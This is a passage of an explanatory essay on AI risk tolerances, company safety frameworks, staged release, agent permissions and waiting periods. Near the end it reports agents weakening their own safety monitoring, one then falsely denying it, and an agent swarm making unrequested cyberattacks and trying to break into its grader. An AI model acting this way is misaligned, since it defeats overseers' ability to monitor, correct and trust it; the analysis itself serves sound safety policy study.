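| 5 attempts a year instead of 20 | 20 |
| 200 attempts a year | 0.5 |
| Only half of the groups use AI | 10 for those that do |
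| A tolerance of 1 in a million a year | 0.005 |
| AI encourages one more group a year to try | 0 |

The tolerance is a choice about values, which people may think is a bad one, while the rest are guesses about facts and could be wrong. Police know about the plots they uncovered, but nobody can count the ones that fizzled out unnoticed. The last row shows how badly a risk model can go wrong by leaving something out. One extra attempt with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success uses up the whole tolerance, even if AI makes the attackers more confident without helping them in any other way.

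Developers still cannot test the limit of 5 in 100,000. Koessler and colleagues mention dividing the problem by having separate assessors estimate AI's effect on each of five stages of an attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon. Suppose an unaided group has a 25 percent chance of getting through each stage, and so about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through all five. If AI helps with only one stage, it may raise the chance of passing that stage from 25 percent to about 26.3 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting so small a difference by the usual statistical standard, an experiment would need about 18,000 people in each of two groups. No developer will run an experiment that large, so developers instead ask whether a model can "significantly help" a novice. They can answer that question with far fewer people, but the answer does not correspond to any particular probability.

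The calculation is more useful for judging safeguards. Suppose a model without safeguards would double an attacking group's chance of success, adding about 100 in 100,000. To stay within the limit of 5 in 100,000, the safeguards would have to deny that help to 19 groups out of 20. A developer can compare this with how often its testers get past the safeguards. The arithmetic also helps people who disagree about a release see whether they differ on the number of attackers, the strength of the safeguards or the risk they would tolerate.

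### Limits in other industries

Other dangerous industries have had limits on risk for decades. Koessler and colleagues collected these examples.

| Activity and harm | Limit |
|---|---|
| US aviation: a failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| British nuclear plants: death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
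| British transport of dangerous substances: an accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels: an accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

An operator whose risk falls between Britain's two lines must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", a duty that goes back to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. The operator may stop only when the cost of a further precaution would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A precaution that costs twice what it saves would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the operator might still have to take it. Critics call the rule vague and say it stifles innovation.

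These limits make the tolerance in the worked example look generous. If a successful attack killed 1,000 people, a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year would be ten times the level Britain considers unacceptable for dangerous cargo. At the acceptable level of 1 in a million, AI could raise each attempt's chance of success by only 5 in 100 million. However, Britain and Switzerland accept risks that differ by a factor of 100,000 for the same number of deaths, so other industries have no single standard for AI regulators to copy.

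Limits on the risk to each individual carry over to AI even less well. Many regulators use a limit of 1 in a million a year, which makes sense for the neighbours of a power station. For a technology that can harm anyone on Earth, the same limit would permit an average of about 8,000 deaths a year, which is equivalent to one catastrophe every thousand years that kills eight million people. The limits that matter for AI are therefore those on single events that kill many people.

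The scope of a limit also affects how strict it is. American regulators used to apply separate limits of 30 in a million to the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast in a rocket launch. They later replaced these with one combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same total. AI developers usually assess each kind of risk separately. If five kinds each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance is close to 5 in 1,000. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers' frameworks often omit a method for judging the total or leave it implicit.

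The British bands would suit AI better than any of the numbers would. A ceiling rules out the worst cases, and the duty to keep reducing risk even below that ceiling means a developer can't stop once its model passes a test. AI regulators could also learn from American nuclear regulators, who use their safety goals mainly to decide what equipment and procedures to require of every plant. Koessler and colleagues similarly want AI regulators to use risk tolerances to set thresholds. The main thing AI lacks is data. Engineers can measure how often a valve fails, and valves don't adapt to repairs, whereas people who want to misuse a model look for ways around its safeguards.

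### Anthropic's policy since 2023

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the original promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". It explained "acceptable" by pairing capability thresholds with safeguards. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Anthropic would apply its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which protect against misuse of the model and against its theft by non-state attackers. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

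That last rule put the burden of proof in the right place, but Anthropic could still change the thresholds and the safeguards. In October 2024 it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running would no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards, but would lead Anthropic to test the model further and prepare those safeguards faster. It also dropped a fixed safety margin, which was meant to ensure that tests gave warning while a model was still a factor of six in scale below a threshold. According to Anthropic's public log of the changes (Anthropic, 2026), tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and the company's methods could not predict margins with confidence. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders.

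Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and some are good, such as not keeping a margin that nobody can measure. But Koessler and colleagues argue for setting limits in advance because companies are tempted to decide afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable. A limit protects against this only if it is harder to revise than the risk estimate.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. The latest revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dates from July. It includes a table that separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams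 will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation itself but doesn't guarantee it.

Anthropic's recommendations and its own plans differ more for more capable systems. Once AI can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends security that would probably have to withstand well-resourced attackers, including states. Its own plan at that point is to pursue ambitious security research, monitor its AI development more closely, test its models and safeguards, and publish risk reports with outside review.

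The demand for a strong argument replaces earlier lists of required controls, which Anthropic found too rigid. Engineers in other industries call such an argument a safety case. Ziosi and colleagues point out that safety cases were designed for mature technical systems and cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, so they may create a false sense of safety. Anthropic also acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Until they do, Anthropic decides for itself and states its conclusions in words rather than numbers. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that it was "very unlikely" to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment. Two readers could agree with that while assuming probabilities that differ by a factor of ten.

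Even a threshold that sounds numerical can be hard to define, as Anthropic admits about one of its own. In February, it set the threshold at AI that could compress two years of progress into one. In April, it explained that this meant doubling the pace at which AI improves, not making researchers twice as productive. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, on a scale that combines computing power and efficiency, they would improve 81-fold at the doubled pace. In July, it added that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI's help.

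### The argument against pausing alone

The old policy implied that Anthropic would stop if it could not keep risks acceptable, and version 3 removed that language. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

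A company that stops alone reduces the total risk only if the risk from others rises by less than its own risk falls. Suppose Anthropic's systems add 1 in 1,000 a year to the risk of a catastrophe and its rivals' systems add 5 in 1,000. If Anthropic stops and nothing else changes, the total falls from 6 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000. But if its customers and researchers move to less careful rivals, whose contribution then rises to 7 in 1,000, the total is higher than before the pause. People on both sides of the argument are guessing how much the risk from rivals would rise.

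Karnofsky also thinks that the old promise distorted Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have obliged the company to stop work, so its staff felt great pressure to find that it had not. There is also a wide grey zone in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky fears that a company that stopped work in the grey zone would seem to be raising a false alarm.

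Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked the change but later accepted much of it. They think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and a report that calls the risk too high but justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding the reports that Anthropic introduced in return.

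But Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the old promise had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. A year later Anthropic widened it to cover any rival that passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The old policy therefore started from strong safeguards that Anthropic could weaken if others did not match them, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards that Anthropic will strengthen if its competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund conclude that it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain a promise it would not follow.

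Honesty is a good reason to drop an empty promise, but it does not explain why Anthropic replaced it with so few others. Williams and Freund suggest some that would have been easy to make, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys its most capable models. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a more hostile commentary, asks whether people had relied on the earlier commitments and whether Anthropic had benefited from that. This is a serious objection to revising a promise, even when the revision is sensible. People who have seen one commitment disappear will rely less on the next, and provisional agreements work only if everyone keeps them until the agreed time for revision.

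*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. This contradicted the earlier prediction that Anthropic would not hold back. The pause does not cover development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive still calls stopping development infeasible and undesirable, but he now wants to slow it down (Amodei, 2026). He proposes a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and limit how fast AI may improve itself. With this proposal, Anthropic's chief executive is pushing harder for regulation, as Williams and Freund had said a company should if it blames collective action for its weaker promises.

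### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Code

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition gives the size of the harm but not the probability that OpenAI would accept, so it is only half of a risk tolerance. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI discloses the change publicly and the change does not meaningfully add to the risk.

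Google DeepMind moved in a similar direction with version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in 2025. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the company now assesses risk "holistically", balances safety with innovation, and may justify a deployment by how little risk it adds relative to competitors. The framework gives no method for any of this, so its score for defining risk tolerance fell. OpenAI's version at least sets conditions that an outsider could check.

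The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs it must set criteria in advance for accepting each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. It may go ahead with a model only if the risks meet those criteria, and it must give its reasons in a report on the model. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it. Developers choose their own criteria, which will normally be levels of capability, so two companies can follow the same rule and accept different amounts of risk.

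The Code's best requirement is a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues list three uncertainties it must cover: the model may become more capable after the assessment, testers may have missed some of its abilities, and users may get around the safeguards. In the worked example, if testers typically find only half of the help that a determined attacker could get, they should stop at a measured rise of 2.5 in 100,000 instead of 5. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks often lack a margin. Anthropic dropped its own on the grounds that nobody could justify a precise figure, but that is as much a reason for a larger margin as for having none.

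### Added risk as a standard

Marginal risk is the risk that a developer adds to what other developers' systems already pose. It is sensible to measure because a model that gives attackers only what they can already get from other models makes little difference, and forbidding it would deprive honest users without making others much safer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this idea to models that anyone can download. Those more capable than the best closed models would get the most intensive testing before release, and those well below that level would get only light checks. The framework acknowledges that most evaluations do not yet systematically compare models with what is already available.

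The size of the marginal risk depends on the baseline, and Koessler and colleagues note that nobody has settled what the baseline should be. It could be a world without AI, a world with today's systems, or one that includes the systems rivals will probably release next year. If the baseline includes rivals' future systems, each company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

Suppose five developers have equally capable models. An attacker needs only one, so having any or all of them available raises the yearly risk of a catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. If one developer withdraws its model, the attacker can use another and the risk stays the same. Each developer can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, yet together they are responsible for the whole increase. The baseline can also rise over time. If each new model is allowed to be 10 percent riskier than the riskiest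 one already available, the risk after ten releases can reach 2.6 times its starting level (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). Downloadable models make this worse because nobody can lower the baseline once people have copies.

One remedy is to fix the baseline. Anthropic does this in a footnote to its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where it compares a team using the model with one that has only the best AI of 2023, so a rival's release can't change the baseline. Another is to set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among developers. If society tolerates a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year from five developers, each might get 1 in 5,000, and a sixth could enter only if the others gave up part of their share. This would be hard to administer, since the risks overlap and nobody can measure them well, but it accounts for total risk, which marginal risk leaves out.

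Anthropic has also made it harder for itself to use the marginal-risk argument quietly. If it considers the industry's total risk high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. Under these rules, everyone else can learn that the company thinks the total is too high, though the rules will not make a bad argument good. A developer can reasonably use marginal risk to decide whether holding back would do any good. But whether the total risk is acceptable is a separate question, and a developer that makes money from the answer should not settle it.

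### Who should choose the number

AI companies currently choose their own acceptable level of risk. In aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, decides how often a catastrophic accident may happen. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set limits for AI as well, because the public bears the harm. They admit that a regulator needs a great deal of expertise to check a company's risk estimates, and that a strict limit gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. Requiring several independent assessors, each estimating only one step of a possible disaster, would make the overall estimate harder to manipulate.

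Most regulators have copied their acceptable level of risk from other industries or other countries. A few have worked it out from costs and benefits. Maritime regulators, for example, estimated how much benefit aviation provides for each death it causes and applied the same ratio to shipping. They measured benefit by company revenue, which would be a poor measure for AI because a scientific discovery may be worth far more to the world than to the company whose model helped make it.

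Some regulators have looked at the risks people already take, such as driving. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated from accident statistics that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from ones imposed on them. If that is roughly right, driving is a bad guide to how much risk people would accept from AI, because people can choose not to drive but can't avoid living in a world with advanced AI. Starr's method also assumes that people are content with the risks they live with. *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, reported a survey in which people said the risks of many common activities and technologies were too high.

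Neither study gives a number for AI, but together they suggest that the limit on the risk of an imposed catastrophe should be much lower than the risks of daily life. They also support asking people for their views instead of inferring them from behaviour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission consulted the public before it adopted its safety goals in 1983. A legislature or regulator could do the same for AI, choose a tolerance for a few well-defined disasters, and leave specialists to work out which abilities and safeguards would keep the risk within it. Because the specialists' estimates will be poor at first, Koessler and colleagues would use the tolerance to inform decisions but not determine them. For example, a company could have to notify the regulator or run further tests if the estimated risk is above the limit.

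The hospital's group could have such a discussion in an evening. Its patients' representative might accept more bad renewals than the pharmacists would, because running out of tablets is also dangerous, or fewer, because patients are the ones harmed. At the first meeting, the group decided how many bad renewals would make it meet again, but nobody asked the patients how many they would accept.

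## How action is limited by staged release, permissions and waiting periods

Once a hospital has decided how many bad renewals it can accept, it still has to keep the agent within that limit. It can restrict whose prescriptions the agent handles, what the agent may do with them, how many it handles and for how long. The group's first agreement set all of these restrictions except the one on volume, because one clinic sends only about forty requests a day.

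In eight weeks, or 40 working days, the agent would make about 1,360 renewals. If one in 500 is bad, the hospital should expect two or three bad ones. Twenty clinics would make about 170,000 renewals in a year of 250 working days, and about 340 would be bad. Using fewer clinics or fewer weeks would reduce the number of bad renewals, but only limiting what the agent may do would reduce how harmful the worst of them could be. Adding warfarin to the list, for example, would hardly change the number of errors, but one of them could kill somebody.

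### GPT-2 in four sizes

Staged release became a familiar idea in AI in 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue any passage a user gave it. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It published a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI restricted only which versions were available, and anyone could download the ones it had published.

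The nine months produced some useful measurements. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the different versions. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the next one 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small last increase as a reason for publishing the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detection program caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

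The credibility scores are the best of this evidence because they bore directly on OpenAI's next step. The lack of misuse is harder to interpret. The stages may have helped, or the full model may have been harmless in February, as some critics said at the time. In August, two graduate students from Brown University published their own model of the full size, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. For the last ten weeks or so of the staged release, OpenAI was therefore withholding something that people could get elsewhere.

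### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In 2026 Anthropic limited the audience for a model instead of its size, and from June the US government did so too.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the model | Who decided | On what basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview: about 50 organisations | Anthropic | The model's skill at finding software flaws |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview: about 150 more | Anthropic | Work with the first partners; newcomers had to meet security requirements |
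| Week of 8 June | Fable 5: the public | Anthropic | Safeguards against some cybersecurity uses |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5: no customers | The US Commerce Department, then Anthropic | A possible way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| 26 June | Mythos 5: about 100 US organisations | The Commerce Department | Two weeks of talks with Anthropic |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol: about 20 customers | The White House and OpenAI | Uncertainty about a more capable model |
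| 1 July | Fable 5: the public again | The Commerce Department | Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks |

In April, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model, warning that it might be used for cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their own defences, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). It gave the model to companies such as Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco in a scheme called Project Glasswing. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison, an independent developer, accepted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that the software industry needed time to prepare.

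Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners at this stage found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that finding them was no longer the slow part. People now had more trouble checking the flaws, reporting them and distributing repairs, a problem that laboratory tests would probably have missed. Anthropic therefore planned to put more of its support into repairs. It also said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release of models this capable.

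Anthropic released Fable 5, a more limited version of Mythos 5, to the public at most ten days after that statement. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) reported that the company withdrew both models the same week. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend access for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", and the company cut off every customer to ensure it complied.

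The evidence for the order is in dispute. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the evidence as a possible method of getting past the safeguards that restrict Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. He found no risk in it that other public models did not also pose, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). The government may have had better evidence than it showed, but people outside the talks could not tell, whereas anyone whose software Mythos had examined could check the flaws it reported.

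The terms of the models' return were also vague. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the ban on Fable because Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's public statement, which refers to an official evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach people who should not have them. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce. None of these accounts specifies a standard that the next developer would have to meet.

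Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, although it is the stronger model. This order is reasonable when the limit is on who can use a model. Releasing a powerful model to a hundred organisations that defend power stations and networks may be safer than releasing a weaker one to the whole public, particularly if some members of the public know how to get past its safeguards.

On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the US government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners and would be "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of conversations with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI said that the model was better at finding and repairing flaws than at attacking, and that it did not cross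 the company's own risk threshold. But the company could not rule out unforeseen risks when people combined the model with other tools, and it gave this as a reason for the phased release. It expected broader availability within weeks and did not want government approval of customers to become the long-term default.

### The power to choose who gets access

A list of approved users gives the organisations on it an advantage and gives whoever writes it power. Glasswing's partners could fix their products before most of their smaller competitors had the same tool. They could also, in principle, look for flaws in other people's software. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected in June that the Trump administration was deciding "company by company who gets access to the newest AI model", with no law or oversight.

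Anthropic defends its choice of partners by arguing that the benefits spread well beyond them. It estimates that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, who are all safer if the partner repairs its software. The second group came from more than 15 countries and included more suppliers of power, water and health care. This is a good argument for choosing those organisations first but a weaker one for stopping there, since Anthropic itself expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools. The first 200 partners are at most 0.2% of that number.

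Trahan's objection applies more strongly to the June lists than to Glasswing. Anthropic explained whom it was choosing and why, and said it meant to expand the list, although it judged the applications itself. The roughly 20 customers for GPT-5.6 were unnamed, and outsiders had no published criteria for judging the choice. If governments are going to approve users, they could at least publish their criteria, set a date when the restriction ends unless renewed, and let rejected applicants appeal. They could also reserve places for organisations with little money and much at risk, such as a small hospital whose records run on old software.

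A developer's staff can still use a model that is withheld from all customers, so the problem remains. For example, Anthropic paused general releases in November. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the reason, which was that the company's misuse classifiers, programs that detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. During such a pause, a company's staff may have a growing lead over the public in what they can do. Anthropic also restricted its employees' use of one advanced model while it tested the model and strengthened its monitoring, which narrows the gap. It has given outside evaluators, including METR, similar access to its models to what employees have, so at least a few outsiders can see what it is withholding.

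### Numbers of users, and copies that nobody can recall

A developer can also limit how many people use a model, how many requests each may make, or how much computing they may buy. These limits work well against ordinary errors, because a tenth of the use causes about a tenth of the harm. They are much less effective against a rare attacker who needs to succeed only once. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a model to attack others. A million users would probably include about ten such people. If the developer kept 100,000 of those users, chosen at random, the chance of including at least one attacker would still be about 63 percent. Limiting access to 50 known organisations gives more protection than the reduction in numbers alone would, because the developer learns something about them from their applications.

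Fifty organisations may still have many thousands of employees, any of whom could lose a password or lend an account. Glasswing's security requirements are meant to reduce this risk. A limit on accounts also fails if a customer builds a service on the model and sells it to the public, so a developer has to count the users of that service as well as its direct customers.

All these limits depend on the model running on computers that the developer or its suppliers control. Some developers publish a model's weights (its parameters), which others can then download and run. After that, nobody can cap the number of users, and anyone with the skill can train the safeguards away. OpenAI could not have withdrawn any of the four versions of GPT-2 the way Anthropic could turn off Fable 5 worldwide in June, so each stage of GPT-2's release was a small irreversible step.

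Staged release can still help a developer that eventually wants to publish a model, even though a published model can't be recalled. The developer can first run the model for a limited audience and watch how people use it. It must also test what the model does after someone has trained it to ignore its safeguards, because the limited stage only shows how the model behaves with its restrictions in place. The Middlebury researchers tested something like this when they trained GPT-2 on extremist writing.

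Keeping the weights private can also fail, because thieves can steal them and competitors can catch up, as the students from Brown did. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. On that estimate, limiting access to Mythos gives defenders perhaps a year to repair their software, and the value of the restriction depends on how much they repair in that time.

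The objection about weights also conflicts with the objection about power. If a company can switch off a model for safety, a government can order it to do so for other reasons. When the order of 12 June arrived, every user of Fable 5 lost access, including Americans whom the order did not mention. They would have kept access to a model they had downloaded. This is the best argument for open weights, and it is strong for models whose worst misuse would cause damage society could repair. For a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, the ability to withdraw it seems worth the risk that officials will abuse that ability, provided that someone independent can review their orders.

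### What an agent may do

Permissions limit what an AI agent may do, whoever is using it. Users can widen them gradually. At first the agent may only read and suggest. Next it submits a plan and carries it out once the user approves. Then it handles ordinary steps alone but asks for confirmation before consequential ones, such as making payments, deleting files or writing to someone outside the organisation. Eventually it carries out a list of permitted tasks without asking, and the user checks a sample of its work.

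Approving a plan takes little effort, because the user reads one page and can correct a misunderstanding before the agent has done anything. However, a plan cannot cover what the agent will discover while working. If the hospital's agent finds two records for one patient with different doses, the plan the pharmacist approved will not specify which dose to use. The agent can handle such surprises by asking the user to confirm a step, but only if it recognises that the step is consequential and the user reads the request before agreeing.

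In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, approved 93 percent of the agent's requests for permission. This might mean that nearly all the requests were fine or that users had stopped reading them. Users who refused 7 percent of requests at random would block only 7 percent of dangerous actions, while users who read carefully might block them all. A company could find out which explanation is closer to the truth by planting harmless requests that anyone paying attention would refuse.

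Anthropic responded by having another AI system approve routine requests and block risky ones, so that people are interrupted less often. In the company's tests on examples from real use, this system missed about one in six of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. That is much better than no review, and possibly better than review by a tired person. It is still too many misses for actions that nobody can undo, which the hospital would want a pharmacist to approve.

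*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, shows how people widen permissions over time. New users of Claude Code let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20 percent of their sessions, while users with several hundred sessions did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as users interrupted it.

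These figures are encouraging, but they don't show that users extended their trust at the right speed. Users who were disappointed with the agent may have quit before their hundredth session, leaving the more trusting users in the experienced group. Experienced users may also have interrupted more often because they set harder tasks. The data also cover programmers, who can usually restore an earlier version of their files. Across its wider customer base, Anthropic found that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions appeared irreversible, but that is still 8,000 in every million.

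The hospital can decide beforehand what record the agent needs before its permissions are widened. It might stop rechecking renewals of one common blood-pressure tablet after 500 correct ones, while still rechecking renewals of other drugs. The permission should cover only that drug and that version of the agent, because 500 correct renewals of one tablet are little evidence that the agent will handle another drug correctly.

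### Instructions that agents read as permission

An agent can also exceed its permissions by interpreting them too broadly. In October 2026 OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents weakened the company's safety monitoring during ordinary software work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards and took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One agent then falsely told its user that it had not weakened them.

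OpenAI thinks the behaviour may be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too stubbornly without wanting to escape supervision. The company says it has no satisfying explanation yet and is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. The benign explanation fits the way the agents used their instructions as a justification, but it fits the false denial less well, since an agent that merely tried too hard to finish a task would have no obvious reason to lie about it afterward. The remedy for the people setting permissions is similar either way, because both an overeager agent and a misaligned one will do less damage if they cannot reach the monitoring.

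Unlike a written instruction, a technical restriction limits an agent even if the agent misinterprets what its author meant. Suppose a manager tells the hospital's agent to clear the morning's requests by noon, and the pharmacist's rechecks are causing a delay. The agent might reason that the manager has authorised it to skip the rechecks. If the pharmacy's software blocks any prescription that still needs a recheck, the attempt fails and appears in the log, so the hospital can find out about the misinterpretation without suffering its consequences.

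Technical restrictions also have gaps, because nobody can list every action that matters in advance. It helps if approval covers only the requested action by default, and not similar actions or the next day's work. But the agent will then ask more questions, and people who already approve 93 percent of requests will become even less attentive. It is therefore better to put the few controls that must never change, such as monitoring and the off switch, entirely beyond the agent's reach than to have it ask about them.

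### Waiting before a model builds its successor

The hospital's eight-week limit ends an action, whereas a waiting period delays its start. For example, the executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their public release, with developers taking part voluntarily. Waiting is useful only if somebody learns something in the meantime, as with the forest in the option-value example.

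Discussing earlier calls for a pause, Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. By September 2026, two developments had changed his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, including one on the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to break into the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

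In early September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow the most advanced AI development if necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours, and both then paused some training.

In the essay's sequel, published on 30 November, Amodei proposes a law that would require a company that has trained a significantly more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait. During this time it may still use the new model for safety and security work, according to *AI*, a newsletter post that lists the company's measures (Parekh, 2026). Amodei calls the wait an experiment.

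Anthropic also postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest part of training, for its next model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the company moved the start from November to January at the earliest. Amodei says that no incident caused the delay. The company used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That count suggests the delay was useful, although it does not show how serious the issues were or how many remain. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

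The 14-day wait prevents a new model from starting work on its successor the day it is finished. This gives people two weeks to find any hidden fault, such as a tendency to weaken the monitoring of other models, before the fault can affect the next generation. Research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable, so the wait delays progress by less than two weeks. Two groups have used simulations to estimate the actual delay for a company that applies the wait to every new model.

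| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

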